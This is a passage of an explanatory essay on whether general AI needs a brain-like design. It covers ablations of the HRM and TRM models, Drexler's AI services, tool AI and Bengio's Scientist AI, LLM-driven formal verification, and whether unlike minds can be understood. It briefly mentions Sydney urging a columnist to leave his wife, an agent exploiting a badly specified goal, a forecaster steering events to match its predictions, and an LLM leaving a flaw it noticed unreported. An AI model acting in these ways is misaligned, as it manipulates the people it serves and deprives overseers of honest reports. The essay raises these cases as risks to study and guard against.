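Orville Wright, however, wrote in a 1941 letter that he could not think of anything the brothers had first learned from watching birds. He said they worked out a principle and then sometimes noticed that birds used it too. If he was right, birds were more useful for checking ideas than for finding them. His account also points to the weakness in Byrnes's reply, which is that nobody could be sure flight didn't require flapping until someone had flown without it.

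Neural networks draw more clearly on biology. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logic devices that are either on or off. LLMs descend from that idea, so today's most successful AI is already partly inspired by the brain. The dispute is over whether general intelligence requires a more brain-like design.

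### A brain-inspired model taken apart

When one group builds a system on brain principles and others test which parts account for its performance, the results can help answer this question, which analogies can't settle. This happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence in Singapore announced in June 2025 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They wanted to address a weakness of LLMs. A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next piece of text. LLMs get around this by writing out their reasoning, which the paper calls "a crutch".

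HRM reasons internally instead. It has two small networks, a fast one for detailed computation and a slow one for planning. They took the arrangement from the brain, where higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, and where feedback connections let the areas refine each other's activity. HRM works as follows:

1. The fast network updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own last state and the slow network's state.
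2. The slow network updates once, using what the fast one has arrived at.
3. The two repeat this cycle, and the model reads an answer from the slow network's state.
4. An outer loop starts the process again from the states already reached, up to 16 times. During training, the model learns from its errors after every round.

Each network has four layers, so a full run amounts to 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of computation. The networks have only 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas large LLMs have hundreds of billions or more.

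The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system sees two or three pairs of colored grids, must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and gets two attempts at each answer. After training on about 1,000 tasks, HRM scored 40.3% on the first version of the benchmark, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an LLM of early 2025. Wang and colleagues also reported a resemblance to mouse brains. The activity of HRM's slow network varied along about three times as many dimensions as that of its fast one, and the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. The researchers noted that this evidence is only correlational.

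They credited the design with nearly doubling the score of a plain transformer of the same size, which got 21%. But that transformer lacked both the outer loop and the two-speed hierarchy, so the comparison couldn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, did experiments to separate their effects and reported them in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The team first confirmed that HRM was worth examining. It scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks from the benchmark's first version, which the team thought impressive for a model of its size, and 2% on 120 tasks from the harder second version.

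They then replaced the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which might explain part of the remaining gap. The outer loop mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with many rounds did over 15 points better even with only one pass at test time.

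ARC Prize also found that HRM mostly learned the particular tasks in the test. Its training set included the worked examples from those tasks, though not the answers it had to produce. HRM scored 31% when trained on those examples alone, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. When it answers, it receives only an input grid and a code number for the puzzle, without the worked examples, and it cannot solve a puzzle whose code was missing from its training.

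In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory went further and dropped the biology altogether. In *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), she objected that the biological arguments made it very hard to tell why HRM had its design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network, where HRM has two four-layer networks. She explained the two states without reference to the brain, describing one as the current answer and the other as working notes that help to improve it. In the results she collected, TRM scored higher than HRM on every test, including difficult Sudokus and mazes.

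| System | Parameters in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| System built on the LLM Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% | – | – |

One of her experiments is especially hard to reconcile with the biological rationale. Looping networks are normally trained by tracing each error back through every step that led to it. Wang and colleagues thought the brain was unlikely to do this, and traced errors only through the last step of each network, which also saved memory. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used that shortcut in TRM, it solved 56.5% of the Sudokus. Tracing errors through a full cycle raised this to 87.4%, the largest gain from any single change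 she reported. TRM later won first place among the papers in the benchmark's annual competition, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Brain inspiration seems to have contributed something. Wang and colleagues presented looping as brain-inspired, and it turned out to matter a great deal, although engineers had already used refinement loops in an earlier design called the Universal Transformer. The evidence on fast and slow states is also mixed. TRM did worse on Sudoku with a single state (71.9%) or with its notes split into several (77.6%) than with two states. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026), Glass, Zhang and Swoboda got a single state to work by making some of its numbers change quickly and others slowly, and reading the answer only from the slow ones. Their model beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on the first version of ARC-AGI and 0.5 on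 the second. So a difference in speed, one of HRM's original brain principles, seems to help. They attribute this to the network being discouraged from memorizing its training examples, which has nothing to do with planning.

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added another level to three models of this kind and found no consistent benefit. However, they trained on a single graphics processor, and the models solved almost no puzzles with or without the extra level, so they left the question open.

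The small model sizes in the table are also a little misleading. Neri and colleagues note that HRM and TRM each use about 449 million additional parameters for the puzzle codes on ARC-AGI. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a small network can still use a lot of computation, because the model runs its few layers many times and answers each puzzle in many transformed versions.

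HRM copied one rough feature of the brain, and no version of it can do anything outside its puzzles, so its history is weak evidence about a full brain-like AI with a learning subsystem and drives. It does show that a system can succeed for reasons other than the biological ones its designers had in mind, and that researchers can discover this only by removing parts of the system and testing it again. The Initiative's larger designs will need the same tests.

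### Are LLMs a route to AGI?

An AGI that borrowed no more from the brain than today's neural networks do would show that general intelligence doesn't require a brain-like design. LLMs are the obvious candidate, but Byrnes thinks they will not become AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AGI will come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. He proposes testing whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human intervention. In June 2026 he still held that LLMs fell absurdly short of this. They could do narrow parts of the job, but someone had to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course, whereas people run businesses without that kind of outside help.

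His underlying reason is that LLMs owe most of their ability to imitating people. He thinks this keeps them close to what people have already worked out, while a society of humans can invent things that no one has shown it. For example, humans invented language from nothing, but an LLM needs language in its training data. He also expected LLMs to stop improving before they became very powerful and dangerous.

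By December 2026 part of this view was out of date. LLM-based systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, so training them to imitate people does not confine them to what people already know. They could also work for long stretches without help. The UK AI Security Institute reported on December 1 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run it completed. The network had no planted weakness, and the model did original security research to get in. Although the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and the network had no defenders, an AI that can do this is dangerous. Progress might still plateau, but LLM-based systems became dangerous before it did.

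Byrnes had also warned against treating exam results as a sign of AGI, citing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on it using tools, up from 8% for the best model in early 2025. His objection holds at any score, since running a company takes more than answering questions.

No LLM-based agent is known to have passed the company test. In the proofs and the break-in, someone else had chosen the goal and success was easy to recognize. Running a company means deciding what to sell, persuading people to buy it and learning from mistakes for years. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But humans supervised that work, and Byrnes's test rules out such help. His point about language also stands,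 because nobody has set up a society of LLMs that had never learned a language.

The test is severe, though. Very few people have ever built a billion-dollar company, and none did it alone. An AI could fail the test and still be an AGI by a less demanding definition. Byrnes says he doesn't care exactly where the line between AGI and other AI lies. But its position matters a good deal to whether AGI requires a brain-like design, because LLMs could meet a less demanding definition first.

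If LLMs did stall, a brain-like design would not necessarily follow. One reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs most obviously lack an equivalent of the areas beneath the cortex. That reader expected AGI to be an LLM with some extra parts, and asked why Byrnes thought the missing ingredient was in the cortex. If adding something like a steering subsystem turned an LLM into an AGI, both sides could claim to have been right.

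## Could narrow or symbolic systems do the work instead?

Byrnes and his critics disagree about how to build a general mind, but some researchers doubt that anyone needs one, because they think many limited systems could together do the work people want from AGI. Other researchers do want general intelligence, and think explicit symbols are a better basis for it than neural networks alone. These views are separate, although most early symbolic programs were also narrow. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system built from neural networks. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is symbolic, but he wanted it to be general, and his team wrote out common sense by hand as millions of logical statements.

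### Services in place of a mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for doing without a general mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks people imagine advanced AI as a mind because they took the idea from idealized models of human decision-makers. He prefers to look at how engineers produce AI systems and what tasks, or "services", those systems perform. Olivia Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes in a text, returns it in another language, and then stops.

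Drexler set out the argument as a series of questions and answers in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. They perform tasks today, and in time they will be able to perform most human tasks.
3. Research and development is also a bunch of tasks, such as writing code and running tests, so AI can automate it too.
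4. Better AI then speeds up the development of still better AI.
5. Eventually people can get a new service developed for whatever they need.

Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. No single service has to be general, because CAIS can develop new services for new tasks. In his view, this comprehensive range of services takes the place of the general ability in AGI.

Suppose a hospital wants software that can spot a rare disease in scans. An AGI would learn the job much as a new doctor does. Under Drexler's plan, one service would collect the scans, another would train a model on them and a third would test it. The hospital would end up with a model that only reads scans for this disease. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents, systems that act on their own to reach goals, were useful products but not central to the picture.

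Drexler accepts that many tasks need broad knowledge. A good translator of novels, for example, has to know about cooking, divorce and the Napoleonic Wars. But he argues that a system can know a great deal about the world while its task stays narrow. He also separates learning from competence. A surgeon learns and operates with the same brain, but developers can train a system and then release a copy that learns nothing further. He allows that human-like learning may be essential for developing general intelligence. If so, it could take place during development, and he argues that human-like skills need not come with human-like goals.

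LLMs have complicated Drexler's case. He expected developers to build broad abilities by combining focused ones, but a single LLM now translates, programs and gives tax advice. A company can still give a copy of that LLM one job and shut it down afterwards, though, which is close to what Drexler meant by a service.

### Tools, and a scientist without goals

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a more political version of the argument. In a 2024 essay he defined "tool AI" roughly as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He thinks it could deliver most of what people hope for from AGI, including better medicine and safer cars. He wants governments to require developers to show that a system is safe before they sell it, as drug companies must, which would keep out any AGI that nobody knew how to control. His co-founder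 Anthony Aguirre is more precise about which systems to rule out. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he objects to systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, but would allow systems that are weak in at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at what it does but has little generality and almost no autonomy.

A tool can therefore be general, provided it doesn't act on its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build such a tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers took human cognition as their model and so pursued intelligence and agency together, although the two can be separated. They say a system's agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and the range of actions it can take. They give the example of a person with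 locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is. The calculation is the ordinary Bayesian one:

P(answer | data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

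Suppose someone asks whether the next patient to take a new drug will suffer liver damage. The system gives a probability of 0.2 to the theory that the drug harms the liver and 0.8 to the theory that it doesn't. If the drug is harmful, half of patients will have liver damage, and if it is harmless, 5% will have it for other reasons. The probability of damage is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14, or 14%. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would predict 5% and badly underestimate the danger.

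Bengio and his co-authors expect this design to get safer with more computing power, because there is one correct set of probabilities and more computation should bring the system closer to it. An agent with a badly specified goal may instead use the extra computation to find better ways of exploiting the flaw. Predictions can also influence events, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote, so a system might learn to make its forecasts come true. To prevent this, Bengio and his co-authors would ask the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist. They also want to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would do harm and block the action if the risk were too high.

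Scientist AI is still a proposal, and its designers admit that it has a serious weakness. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Together, the person and the AI would form an agent. A short program could take the person's place, so the main barriers to turning the tool into an agent are legal limits and restrictions on who can use it.

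### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. A program that needs a person to approve each trade it recommends will lose money to one that trades by itself. Second, agents may become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. So even a developer who wanted only an excellent tool might have to put an agent inside it.

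In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault recalls that Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife in 2023, could affect the world only by talking to someone. He calls the preference for tools laudable, but expects companies to keep building agents because automation is profitable. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only way out, and hope that a safe way to get most of the benefits would make it easier to agree on rules.

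Drexler answers that competition puts much less pressure on some decisions than on others. A missile defense system has seconds to respond, so its operators have a strong reason to let it act alone. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has weeks. Its board can ask an AI for options, compare them and make the decision itself, with almost no loss of speed. This works only while the board can judge the advice. If the AI's recommendation always turned out to be best, the directors would learn to approve whatever it proposed. Drexler also warns that competition may favor AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", and that AI services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

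Bengio's design is also a partial answer to the claim that agents learn better. A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can work out which experiment would reduce it most, and a person can decide whether to run that experiment. Branwen could reply that choosing experiments is the kind of behavior he meant. Choosing an experiment because it is informative still differs from choosing it for its effect on the world, though it may be hard to tell from outside which a trained network is doing.

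So far companies have mostly behaved as Branwen and Mineault expected, and even the strictest recent uses of symbolic checking rely on LLM agents. This is evidence against the prediction that tools will prevail by themselves. It is weaker evidence against Tegmark's position, because he wants governments to change the rules under which companies compete.

### Why programmers could not write down what a child knows

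Researchers who favor symbolic AI have to explain why it stalled the first time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yamakawa distinguished "adult" from "child" abilities. People learn adult abilities such as logic and arithmetic late, from explicit instruction, and can state the rules, so programmers could code them. Small children learn to recognize objects and move them around, but nobody can explain exactly how, so programmers had no rules to write down. As a result, machines that could do sums well beyond any adult's ability could not pick up a toy.

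The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level and very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought it arose because evolution had improved seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly and consciously. It is hard to define what a cup looks like, for example, because many cups have no handle, a cup seen from above is a circle, and a vase may have the same outline.

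Deep learning avoided the difficulty by letting networks learn from examples, so nobody had to write the rules down. Yamakawa said that both kinds of ability were now available to AI researchers and that one major problem was how to connect them. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, would agree with him about that, whether or not they think AI should be modeled on the brain.

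### What symbols might add

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of relying on deep learning alone, has argued since the 1990s that thinking requires variables. In one of his early experiments, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it still gave 0 as the last digit. The part of the network that produced that digit had been trained only to output 0, and what the other parts had learned about copying did not carry over to it. A program that computes f(x) = x copies odd numbers correctly because x can stand for any number.

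In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid that would learn from large amounts of data and also manipulate symbols. It would have a large store of explicit knowledge, ways to reason with it, and detailed models of the things and people around it. The copying experiment shows how a network can miss a rule that seems obvious to people, but that network was tiny, and today's LLMs copy odd numbers without trouble. The experiment doesn't settle how much of this weakness more data and computation can overcome. If Sutton's Bitter Lesson holds here, they will overcome most of it.

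Other neurosymbolic researchers build systems that create their own symbols. In DreamCoder (2021), by Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, a neural network suggests short programs that might solve a task, and the system runs them to see which ones work. It then saves useful pieces of code in a library and uses them to build later programs. The library serves as a set of learned concepts that a programmer can read.

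In early 2025, many AI researchers shared the doubt about neural networks. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a panel report published that March, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This gives Marcus only limited support. Byrnes, for example, also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, but he wants to find out what the cortex does rather than add a logic program. The respondents also answered before LLM-based systems proved long-standing conjectures in 2026. And "current approaches" now include LLMs that run code and submit their proofs to a checker, so it is hard to say whether their progress is evidence for neural networks or for hybrids.

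### A network that proposes and a program that checks

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is a modern hybrid. It applies the method behind AlphaZero to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. As a simple example, suppose it has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It starts with a = 2k and b = 2m, where k and m are whole numbers, and has to find a whole number n such that a + b = 2n.

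1. The neural network reads what the system knows so far and what remains to be proved.
2. It proposes several possible next steps and gives each a probability. Here it might suggest setting n = k × m, or n = k + m.
3. Lean tries each step and reports what would be left to prove. Both suggestions are legal. The first leaves 2k + 2m = 2km, which is false for most numbers, and the second leaves 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
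4. A search program continues from the more promising position. If the network now claims that the two sides are already identical as written, Lean rejects the step. If it proposes the rule for multiplying out brackets, Lean accepts it, and nothing remains to be proved.
5. The network trains on the finished proof, so that steps like the successful ones become more likely in similar positions. It also learns to estimate how many steps a position still needs, which helps it to abandon bad ones such as n = k × m sooner.

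AlphaProof combines a neural network with Lean, a symbolic proof checker. The network suggests promising steps, which may be wrong, and Lean checks whether each step is valid, though not whether it is useful. Because Lean has checked the finished proofs, nobody has to take them on trust, and each one is used to improve the network. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems this way and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

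An LLM can also use a checker without learning anything from it permanently. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an LLM hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the LLM try again. The only code people need to trust is the checker, which is a small program, so he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

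### What a proof about software covers

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a project by Anthropic and a company named Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the software survived the inputs tried. For each test, Claude had to prove that the software would survive every possible input.

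EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established this. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the results, and the project took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic is developing a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, where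 certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, in which each program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover code that a program loads while running or faults in real hardware. A library may also have functions that no fuzz test reaches. Most importantly, the proofs are about crashing, and a program can be useless or harmful without crashing. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy the same property.

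A proof can cover more than crashes if someone first writes down what the program should do. The same project proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format matches the published standard. It also built an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a written description of the language's rules. The proof can't show how well that description fits the Python people use, so this had to be tested. According to OpenNET, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were all known edge cases.

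Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, and they say that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

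Google DeepMind faced the same problem when it verified the software behind the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without human help. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. People still have to trust some 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, that describe the processor and state what "secure" means. A patient expert could read those lines, but an error in them could make the rest prove the wrong thing.

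Cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to be secret, but nobody has a comparable definition of an AI that treats people well. Bengio and his co-authors think the difference between right and wrong behavior probably can't be stated formally without listing every case. If so, a proof checker could verify that an AI's software won't crash or that it keeps a message private, but not that the AI's aims are good.

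### What people would understand

If Drexler and Tegmark are right that services or tools can do the work, Yamakawa's argument is somewhat weaker. He assumed that people would have to live with machines more intelligent than themselves and talk to them. People don't need to share a way of thinking with a system that only reads scans. Its users need to know what it is for, how often it is wrong and what it can affect. Drexler argues that people can control a network by limiting the information and resources it receives, even if its inner workings are obscure.

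A narrow system may still learn something other than its intended task. A system that reads medical scans can do well in testing because it has learned to recognize the portable scanner that doctors use for the sickest patients, then fail at a hospital with different equipment. Such errors are easier to find when the task is narrow, because testers know what the right answers look like. With a general agent, they would first have to work out what it was trying to do.

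Symbols help with another kind of understanding, because each step is explicit and follows a stated rule, but a long computation can still be hard to follow. OpenNET puts the proofs in Anthropic's project at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for each program, while Keles gives a total of a billion. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need about a week to read the proof for one program. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a similar expansion in mathematics. The theorem's first proof was 129 pages long, and Claude used 13 million lines of Lean to formalize the theorem.

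In all of these projects the proposer was an LLM, and its reasons for trying one step before another are spread over billions of numbers. This doesn't harm the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. It would matter if the LLM had noticed a serious flaw outside the specification and not reported it, because the checker would still accept the proof.

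## Why might a mind unlike ours be hard to understand?

A proof checker lets people rely on a machine's proof without knowing why the machine wrote it that way, but most work has no such checker. Anyone who lets an AI run a hospital will want some idea of what it will do next and what it is trying to achieve. Yamakawa's claim implies that people would find this harder to work out with a machine that doesn't think like them, but he didn't explain why. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, offered an explanation in January 2023, as half of an argument he called an anthropomorphic AI dilemma.

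### Finding another person's thought in yourself

Benson-Tilsen's dilemma concerns an AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person competent at it. He argues that such an AI either works much as people do on the inside or it doesn't, and that both possibilities cause trouble, though he admits there are plenty of cases in between. To be human-like in his sense, an AI would have to share most of the underlying sources of human ability, not just lose its temper or be slow at arithmetic. He assumes that nobody understands most of these sources yet.

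Benson-Tilsen expects people to have trouble understanding a mind unlike ours because of the way they understand each other. Suppose a colleague looks into her empty cup and stands up. You know she is going for coffee, and that she will give up if the machine is broken and won't take yours. What the thought of getting coffee leads her to do depends on other things in her mind, such as what she knows about kitchens, how much she wants the coffee and what she considers rude. You can predict her behavior without a theory of colleagues because you have a similar thought in a similar mental context, so yours can stand in for hers. Benson-Tilsen calls this "gemini modeling", from the Latin for twins.

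Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had made a similar point in *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the website Read the Sequences. The brain is too complicated for anyone to predict another person's behavior by modeling each cell. People can predict each other only by using their own brains to imitate the other person's, and this fails with a mind whose emotions they have never felt. For example, an alien without a sense of humor could watch a Marx Brothers film and not understand why anyone would want to see it.

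A machine whose abilities come from different sources than ours has thoughts with no counterpart in a human mind. Researchers might find a pattern of activity inside it that appears whenever someone mentions a coffee cup, and reasonably label it "coffee cup". But the label wouldn't help them much in predicting what the machine will do with coffee cups, because that depends on the rest of the machine.

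People get along with minds whose workings they can't see. A rider, for example, can know when her horse will shy. Benson-Tilsen accepts that such familiarity can be enough while the mind keeps using its abilities in the same kind of situation. He expects it to fail when the kind of situation changes, and thinks any powerful mind will go through many such changes. An AI might manage a warehouse for years and then take over the company's purchasing. From experience, its employers would know that it keeps the shelves full but not whether it would buy stolen goods to do so, though they could make a decent guess about a human manager.

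A close copy of someone's thoughts gives you a better basis for predicting what they will do in a new situation than their past behavior does, but your prediction can still be wrong. For example, you may misjudge how a friend will act once they become your boss.

The remaining option is to study the machine until someone can explain how it works. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is hard even for the sources of human ability, and harder for foreign ones, because the researcher has no version of them to consult and can observe only their parts, history, inputs and outputs. Yudkowsky's essay gives an encouraging precedent. Natural selection builds complicated things without thoughts or emotions, and biologists used to make mistakes by imagining themselves in its place. They learned to stop and now understand it well. But he says this took a major academic fight, and that the sane view might not have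 prevailed without overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics. Natural selection is also probably much simpler than a machine that could do nearly any human job.

### What if the machine does think like us?

According to Benson-Tilsen, a human-like AI avoids these difficulties, but its developers could make it far more capable very quickly. Besides the general advantages of running on computers, he argues that ideas become more useful when combined with other ideas. A person can hold only so many, but a machine with a much larger equivalent of the cortex could recall the most relevant thought anyone has ever had whenever it was needed. Also, if one copy of the AI found a better way of doing mathematics, ten thousand others could have it too.

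He also points out that people die before they get much practice at the longest tasks. A scientist might choose a research program three or four times in a career, and may never find out whether the last choice was right. A mind that lasted for centuries could learn from hundreds of such choices. Benson-Tilsen expects returns to grow faster than the resources put into the machine, so AI would quickly go from human-level to vastly superhuman.

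The sources of ability that a brain-like AI shares with people would make it understandable, but they would also help it surpass people. This is a problem for anyone who wants such an AI so that people can talk to it. It also isn't clear how long the AI would stay understandable. Benson-Tilsen says that someone who shares a source of ability with a machine can still understand it in a new situation, but this is harder if the machine has ten thousand times as many ideas to combine. Even someone who shared all of its ways of thinking might not have time to work through its thoughts.

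He is not certain the dilemma holds, and asks whether something could be generally capable and easy to understand without having much in common with people. He also allows that some behavior, in areas such as law, negotiation and proof, may be predictable whatever produces it. Two people who want different things and reason differently can still keep the same contract, and a valid proof is valid whoever found it. But he doesn't see how to specify such constraints for a mind that keeps growing unless someone understands what drives it.

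### Minsky's case for conversation with aliens

The opposite argument is also strongest when applied to proof. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people would be able to converse with intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. His reasoning applies to problem-solvers in general, so it covers machines too. He called his own arguments "very weak" at the outset.

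Minsky argues that every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to keep track of them. The concept of a thing helps to manage space and what fills it, and the concept of a goal helps to manage time. The concept of a thing also makes learning possible. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features (2⁵⁰), and a mind that treated each combination as a separate case would never see the same scene twice. Grouping features into objects lets a mind recognize a tiger in new surroundings. For similar reasons, he expects aliens to break hard problems into easier ones and to look for causes.

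His other argument, which he calls sparseness, is about how many simple ideas there are. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine every possible computer program, starting with the simplest. They used Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The rest, which were the only ones that did anything interesting, all did the same thing. They kept lengthening a string of symbols by one, which is a kind of counting.

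A machine could count with just two rules. If there is a mark, it moves right, and if there is a blank, it writes a mark and moves right. Minsky found that a machine that did something similar to counting, but not the same, would have to be much more complicated. There are so few short sets of rules that two of them are unlikely to have nearly the same results. Any mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones should therefore come across ordinary counting first.

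Arithmetic shows how rigid the results can be. Suppose someone wanted a number system just like ours, except that 139 and 145 were the same number. Their difference, 6, would then have to be zero, so 4 + 5 would be 3, and adding sheep to a flock could make it smaller. Mathematicians use such systems, but they don't work for counting sheep. Minsky concludes that people can communicate perfectly about numbers because there is nothing similar that they could mean instead.

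It is doubtful that this applies to neural networks, since they don't search through programs in order of length. Gary Marcus's copying network, trained only on even numbers, is a counterexample of a sort. Copying is about as simple as a rule can be, but the network learned a different rule that gives the same answers for every even number. Minsky could answer that a learner that also had to handle odd numbers would have learned the simpler rule. If so, sparseness depends on how varied the machine's experience is, and a machine that has practised only one kind of problem may have ideas that only appear to match ours.

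Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has spent decades exploring simple programs, concludes in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that almost any program whose behavior isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as anything else, including a human brain. He therefore counts the weather as an alien intelligence, but one too different from ours for people to understand. He thinks minds communicate through "robust concepts" that survive translation from one mind to another, but only if the minds are similar enough. For example, the human idea of excitement may carry over to dogs, but probably not to the weather.

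The disagreement is partly over what to call intelligent. Minsky reserves the word for the ability to solve hard problems quickly, so he would deny that storms are intelligent. His definition seems more useful for understanding AI, because AI, unlike the weather, might be given responsibility for something like a hospital. But Wolfram's examples show that simple rules can produce complex behavior, and Minsky's first few thousand machines were a tiny sample.

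Minsky also concedes that we might be unable to communicate with aliens who had evolved far beyond us, a case more relevant to the superintelligence Yamakawa had in mind. Minsky says his arguments may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He hopes that people could still talk to whatever remained of the mechanisms such advanced aliens use to keep account of space and time, but that conversation would be very limited.

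### A language that starts from numbers

Minsky dedicated his essay to the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, who had designed Lincos, a language for radio messages to extraterrestrials. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) explains how recipients could learn Lincos from the messages themselves. He could not rely on shared words or point at objects, so he started with numbers, representing each one as a series of pulses.

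His first idea was to send four pulses, an unknown word, two pulses, another unknown word, and six pulses. The listener was meant to conclude that the words mean "plus" and "equals". But they could also mean "equals" and "subtracted from", since 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. So he introduced "equals" alone, in messages such as "4 equals 4", and added "plus" only once "equals" was clear. Variables and logic came later. To teach units of time, he would send a long pulse with a number giving its length.

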